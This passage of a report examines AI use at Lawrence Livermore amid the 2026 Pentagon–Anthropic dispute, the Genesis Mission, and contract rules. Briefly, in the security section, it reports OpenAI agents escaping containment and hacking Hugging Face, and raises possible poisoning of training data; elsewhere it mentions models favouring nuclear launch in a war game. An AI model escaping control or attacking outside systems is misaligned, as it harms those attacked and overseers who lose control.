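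The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) points out.

| Government action in 2026 | Whom it covered | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin barred the agencies in the case from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's commercial ban, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Lin ruled it unlawful |
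| Designation under section 3252, March 3 | Suppliers to sensitive Pentagon systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law, March | Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them | Appeals court upheld it |

The surviving exclusion applies to work for the Pentagon, so Livermore could apparently keep using Claude for DOE projects but might have to exclude it from Pentagon ones. The two may be hard to separate in practice. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

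On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). There appears to have been no decision on the petition and no settlement by early December.

### Whether Livermore staff lost Claude

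Neither Livermore nor NNSA appears to have stated publicly whether staff lost access in March, or whether they have it now.

NNSA's instruction is the best evidence of an interruption. FedScoop also listed DOE's national laboratories among the organisations that might be removing Anthropic from their systems, but it inferred this from inventories of where agencies used AI. A pause on NNSA-funded work is a looser measure than the Office of Personnel Management's announced outright block on Claude. Livermore could have shut down every account or stopped only certain projects.

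There is some evidence that the contract survived. In the summer, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated, and Lin attributed this to her injunction. If Livermore cut off access when NNSA gave its instruction and restored it as soon as the injunction took effect, staff were without Claude for about a month. DOE's review could have delayed its return, and the department doesn't seem to have published the outcome.

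In June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns, and lifted the ban some weeks later, Newsday reported. The ban was unrelated to the February order.

By late November, Anthropic was openly selling to government again. Its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026), dated November 30, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 and two other models to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for US government customers. The offer is for cyber defence, so it doesn't show what Livermore's researchers can use.

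### The Genesis Mission and its many suppliers

DOE was widening its choice of AI companies before the dispute began. Like OpenAI, Anthropic joined the Genesis Mission in December 2025. Anthropic described a multi-year partnership on energy, biology and scientific productivity that could affect all 17 national laboratories. It planned to offer researchers Claude and a team of engineers, who would build agents for DOE's hardest problems and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Much of Anthropic's wording is tentative. The company "seeks to provide" this access and refers to "potential future arrangements".

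The Genesis Mission Consortium was set up in February 2026, the month of Trump's order, to bring companies and government researchers together in working groups. On October 8 the White House announced that 11 partners had pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million or so, but Wilkinson doesn't give separate amounts for those two.

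These sums are hard to compare with ordinary funding. Companies presumably value the credits they pledge at their own prices, and providing them may cost much less. Even so, OpenAI's share is far larger than its July offers to Genesis researchers. Anthropic's contribution is more surprising, because the White House announced it less than two weeks after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

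Wilkinson reported that large teams needed a commercial partner to apply for DOE's $293 million Genesis funding programme, and that companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 team awards.

Livermore leads ten of the first-phase Genesis projects and contributes to 19 more, according to the laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Its researchers have built agents that can set up and troubleshoot supercomputer programs, and an AI "co-scientist" that analyses unfamiliar data and builds tools to visualise it. The laboratory doesn't name the language models behind either system or any company that supplies them. Google and xAI both held Pentagon agreements like Anthropic's, but it is unclear whether either has a similar arrangement with Livermore.

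## Arguments over commercial models in nuclear weapons work

People who argue about AI in nuclear work often have different uses in mind. Some mean office and coding help, such as summarising a report, some mean weapons science, such as simulating an ageing warhead, and others mean the decision to use a weapon. Livermore's known arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic cover office help, coding and science. There is no public evidence that they extend to launch decisions.

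In *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, Scoles (2026) quotes Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, who places nuclear uses of AI on a "stupid-benign spectrum". Checking the grammar of a nuclear-policy memo is at the benign end. Putting AI in charge of launches is at the stupid end, and Lin says nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants that. Seven of the 26 research challenges DOE set for the Genesis Mission concern nuclear weapons and national security, including tracing radioactive material to its source and searching old weapons-test data. Scoles places these seven somewhere between the two ends.

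Some critics have confused using AI in nuclear weapons work with giving it control of the weapons. Futurism's *Doomsday Clocking In* said OpenAI's January 2025 agreement came at a precarious moment to be "handing over any amount of control over nuclear weapons" to AI, but the agreement gave AI no such control. Bob Webster, deputy director of weapons at Los Alamos, complained to Vox that people "think we're building Skynet", the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

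A better-founded worry is that AI could sway the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's policy is to keep a human in every such decision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, asked how far AI would affect that human's judgement. In a war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. This concern is about military command, in which Livermore has no role.

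### Industry's lead and the alternatives

Laboratory leaders defend commercial models mainly by arguing that nobody else can afford to build anything as good. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), Pruet, then head of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos and first author of its o1-preview study, said companies were "so far ahead" that working with them was "the only possible path".

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, has called all US government spending on AI "a rounding error" compared with industry's. In GovCIO's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he added that the government could no longer "set the terms" or take five to seven years to make a purchase. The spending gap is real, though Williams was speaking at an Amazon cloud-computing conference, where his message was welcome. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’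 AI Partnerships*, a 2025 law gave DOE $150 million to have its laboratories build AI models with industry. OpenAI alone later pledged more than that in tools and credits to the Genesis Mission.

In July 2024, six months before the OpenAI agreement, Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024) reported that Los Alamos researchers were preparing to deploy internal language models. In an August 2026 fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still proposed using its experimental data, including weapons-test data, to build "frontier-class AI models", given sustained investment. This proposal is hard to reconcile with Pruet's "only possible path", unless the laboratory means to build the models with a company.

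AI companies lack secret nuclear test data, but that data alone could not produce a general-purpose model. The United States carried out a little over 1,000 nuclear tests, whereas language models learn their general abilities from enormous quantities of text. Training an existing model further on the classified records would be more practical.

An open-weight model would make this possible without a supplier's permission. Its developer publishes the weights, so a laboratory can copy them onto a classified network, adapt them and keep them indefinitely. Livermore has been helping to improve AMD's open software for AI, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). That should make it easier to run such models on El Capitan, which uses AMD chips.

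Open software is already common in defence. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* points out that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on systems derived from Linux. Open-weight models are harder to inspect than Linux, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line as engineers read source code, and developers often keep the training data private.

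Even so, the case for commercial models is weaker on a classified network than online. It depends on the commercial model being better than the alternatives, and if Venado still runs o3, a free model from 2026 may well be better. The laboratories have not published a comparison on weapons problems that would answer the question.

### Errors without nuclear tests to catch them

The most specific objections concerning Livermore come from Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group. Its *Project Genesis at LLNL* describes how an AI tool could miss a hazard, rely on outdated records or give an answer "that sounds more certain than it is". A wrong summary of a safety requirement might determine what protective equipment workers wear, or whether a job goes ahead. The group also fears that planning software will schedule experiments faster than staffing, maintenance and waste handling allow. It gives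 no example of either problem at Livermore.

Much of this concerns paperwork, so using AI for office tasks is not always low-risk. A bad summary of the rules for handling high explosives, for example, could lead to an injury.

Without nuclear tests, an error in weapons science may take longer to detect. A mistaken belief about how plutonium ages could persist for years and lead the laboratories to trust a faulty weapon or replace sound parts at great expense.

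*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that general-purpose models used in defence should meet the established standards for safety-critical systems. It contrasts the rush to deploy military AI with the standards that have long governed nuclear systems. The paper is about the military. Its argument applies less directly to the laboratories, because a weapons scientist can usually spend weeks checking an answer, while soldiers may have to act on one within minutes.

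Livermore's leaders rely on checking the models' output. The laboratory stresses validation in its account of its AI work, and its director, Kim Budil, promises that staff will deploy the tools "responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact". Scientists can run a model's suggestion, such as a new capsule design, through simulation codes they have already compared with old test records and laser experiments, so a bad suggestion fails on the computer and wastes only time.

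This safeguard is weaker when the model writes the simulation. GPT-5 did so in Brian Spears's fusion trial, and his check missed a gap in the program. AI may soon write much more of the laboratories' software. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Vox, "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business". If AI does take over more of that work, the laboratories will need tests that were not written by the model that wrote the code.

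They will also need people who can recognise a wrong answer. Junior scientists have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI now does. Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the Los Alamos AI office, said the laboratory had to be "intentional" about training the next generation.

Tri-Valley CAREs wants DOE and Livermore to make their promises of human oversight specific. It asks for rules on when staff may use AI, independent verification, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI-assisted recommendation proves wrong. Felicia Ziomek, a Livermore resident, goes further in *Letter to the Editor* and calls for an independent safety review of every high-risk decision. The group's demands seem reasonable given the published trials, in which fluent answers sometimes contained errors that only an expert would notice.

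### Secrecy and the companies' own security

Myshatyn of Los Alamos warned at a 2025 conference that a data exposure at the laboratory could become a geopolitical or physical threat (AI Engineer, 2025). Running o3 on a closed network removes the most obvious risk, but staff who use a cloud service have to keep classified facts out of their questions.

That may not be enough. If dozens of Livermore engineers asked a cloud chatbot about the same adhesive in one month, each question could be harmless, but together they might reveal which part of a warhead was causing trouble.

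In July 2026, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, proposed a test for this kind of information. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that the test is based on whether the information is tied to the government's use of AI, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record reveals it. The General Services Administration (GSA) included a very similar definition in a new contract clause for AI purchases.

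*Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier paper from the AI Now Institute, argues that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems. The institute's *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* calls for keeping military AI separate from commercial systems. A central concern is that adversaries could extract personal data from the models, which matters far more for military targeting than for plutonium research.

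The broader point about attacks does apply to the laboratories, because disconnecting a computer from the internet does not remove what a model learned beforehand. If someone had planted misleading material in o3's training data, its effects would have remained in the weights that were carried to Los Alamos in briefcases. There is no public evidence that anyone did so.

The companies' record gives some grounds for caution. *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. Less than two weeks after his remarks, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson had left the company's safety team. Robinson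 argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

The Hugging Face breach shows that OpenAI could lose control of agents on its own systems, though it is not evidence that the company leaked a laboratory's secrets. That risk is a reason for Livermore to limit what an agent can reach. Venado's isolation would stop an agent from attacking an outside website, but not from misusing files inside the network that staff had given it access to.

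### Who can withdraw or change a model

AI suppliers can restrict how their models are used, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made officials worry that this could happen in an emergency. A defence official told reporters that when the Pentagon asked about using Claude for missile defence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that officials could call and "we'd work it out". Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile-defence uses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

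A disagreement over terms would be less dangerous at Livermore than in more urgent work, because weapons research rarely has to be finished in minutes. In 2026 the threat to the laboratory's access came from the government, when NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

Replacing everything built around a model takes longer than replacing the model itself, which can be quick. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff have to disconnect each integration separately and that any replacement on a classified system needs new security approvals. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". She also worried that users who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

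These remarks were about the Pentagon, but the last problem could be worse in science, because a team that has tested one model on its own calculations would have to repeat the tests after switching to another. Livermore's exposure to such a change depends on where the model runs.

| Arrangement | Who could stop or restrict its use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in a commercial cloud | Anthropic or the government | Unsuitable for classified data |
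| OpenAI model on Venado | The government or Los Alamos; OpenAI only through the licence | Falls behind unless someone brings in a new version |
| Open-weight model on a laboratory computer | The government or the laboratory | Hard to check for hidden flaws |
| Model built by the laboratories | The government or the laboratory | Cost |

Livermore's February 2026 slides listed Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Google as companies with which it had held science jam sessions or continuing discussions. Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but the lab would still depend on the industry as a whole.

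In an online discussion of Pruet's interview, *A conversation about AI for science with Jason Pruet*, one commenter warned that such partnerships "can end in capture". Another replied that laboratories already depend on companies for their computers and operating systems. They do, but a company that sells a supercomputer does not normally decide which questions scientists may use it to study.

The new GSA clause strengthens the government's position. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend use of a language model at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed performance problems. Suppliers have seven days to report changes that substantially weaken a model's safeguards, make it more biased or degrade its answers. If the government ends a contract because the supplier is at fault, the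 supplier's liability for removing the system is capped at 25% of the affected order.

The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) praises the clause for combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. A laboratory would benefit from such terms because its scientists could compare the old and new models on their own problems before switching.

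However, the clause probably does not cover Livermore's existing arrangements. The law firm Alston & Bird described the draft as intended for GSA's government-wide contracts. The final version generally exempts AI that a contractor uses only internally, and Livermore is run by a contractor. The laboratory may have to negotiate similar protections itself unless it buys through GSA or a contracting officer decides otherwise.

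The clause also would not have prevented the disruption of 2026, because it protects the government against suppliers. Livermore also needs some protection against sudden decisions in Washington. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the wording on factual and objective answers still left officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor".

The clause could also make open-weight models harder to adopt. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were concerned about the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then relaxed its rules on foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exemption did not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

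### Public scrutiny and the spread of weapons knowledge

The public knows more about the Pentagon's AI contracts than about the laboratories' agreements only because of a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through the suit. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provided for the Pentagon and the company to share information with each other. These agreements do not show whether Livermore has accepted similar terms.

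Tri-Valley CAREs fears that AI will make the laboratory even harder to scrutinise. Residents normally learn about its work from environmental documents, safety analyses and public meetings, which don't have to include what a proprietary model contributed to a decision. The group wants Livermore to disclose the funding, locations, participating companies and connections to weapons work of the Genesis projects that the laboratory leads or has joined.

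The group also argues that most of Livermore's AI work must relate to weapons, because about 89% of the laboratory's requested budget for fiscal 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities. According to Livermore, Defense Programs made up about 65% of its total funding in 2024. The two percentages probably count different things. Both show that weapons are the laboratory's main business, but neither measures how staff use AI.

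The AI Jam's rules let participating companies train models on conversations the laboratories had reviewed. GSA's June 2026 draft clause, by contrast, would bar suppliers from training on government data, according to PubKGroup. Training could make commercial models more useful to the laboratories, but taxpayers, having paid for the expertise, might pay again for the product. Training could also pass specialised knowledge to customers outside the government, which makes the laboratories' review of the data important.

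Cooperation with companies has a clear advantage in limiting nuclear proliferation. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company* that Anthropic was working with NNSA and the national laboratories on its nuclear risk classifier, which is hard to build without access to secret knowledge. This is a good reason to share expertise about safeguards, but the laboratories can do that without using the company's model in their own weapons research.

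Some opponents object to nuclear weapons themselves, so better safeguards and more reliable models would not resolve their objections. On August 6, 2026, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, activists gathered outside Livermore's West Gate to demand nuclear abolition, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *What's New*. Ziomek warned that AI could speed up weapons building just after the expiration of New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals.

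Los Alamos scientists counter that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, those weapons should work, according to Vox. An abolitionist might welcome the safer explosives that Mike Lang hopes to find with AI but would object to his cheaper weapon components, and more capable models would strengthen that objection.
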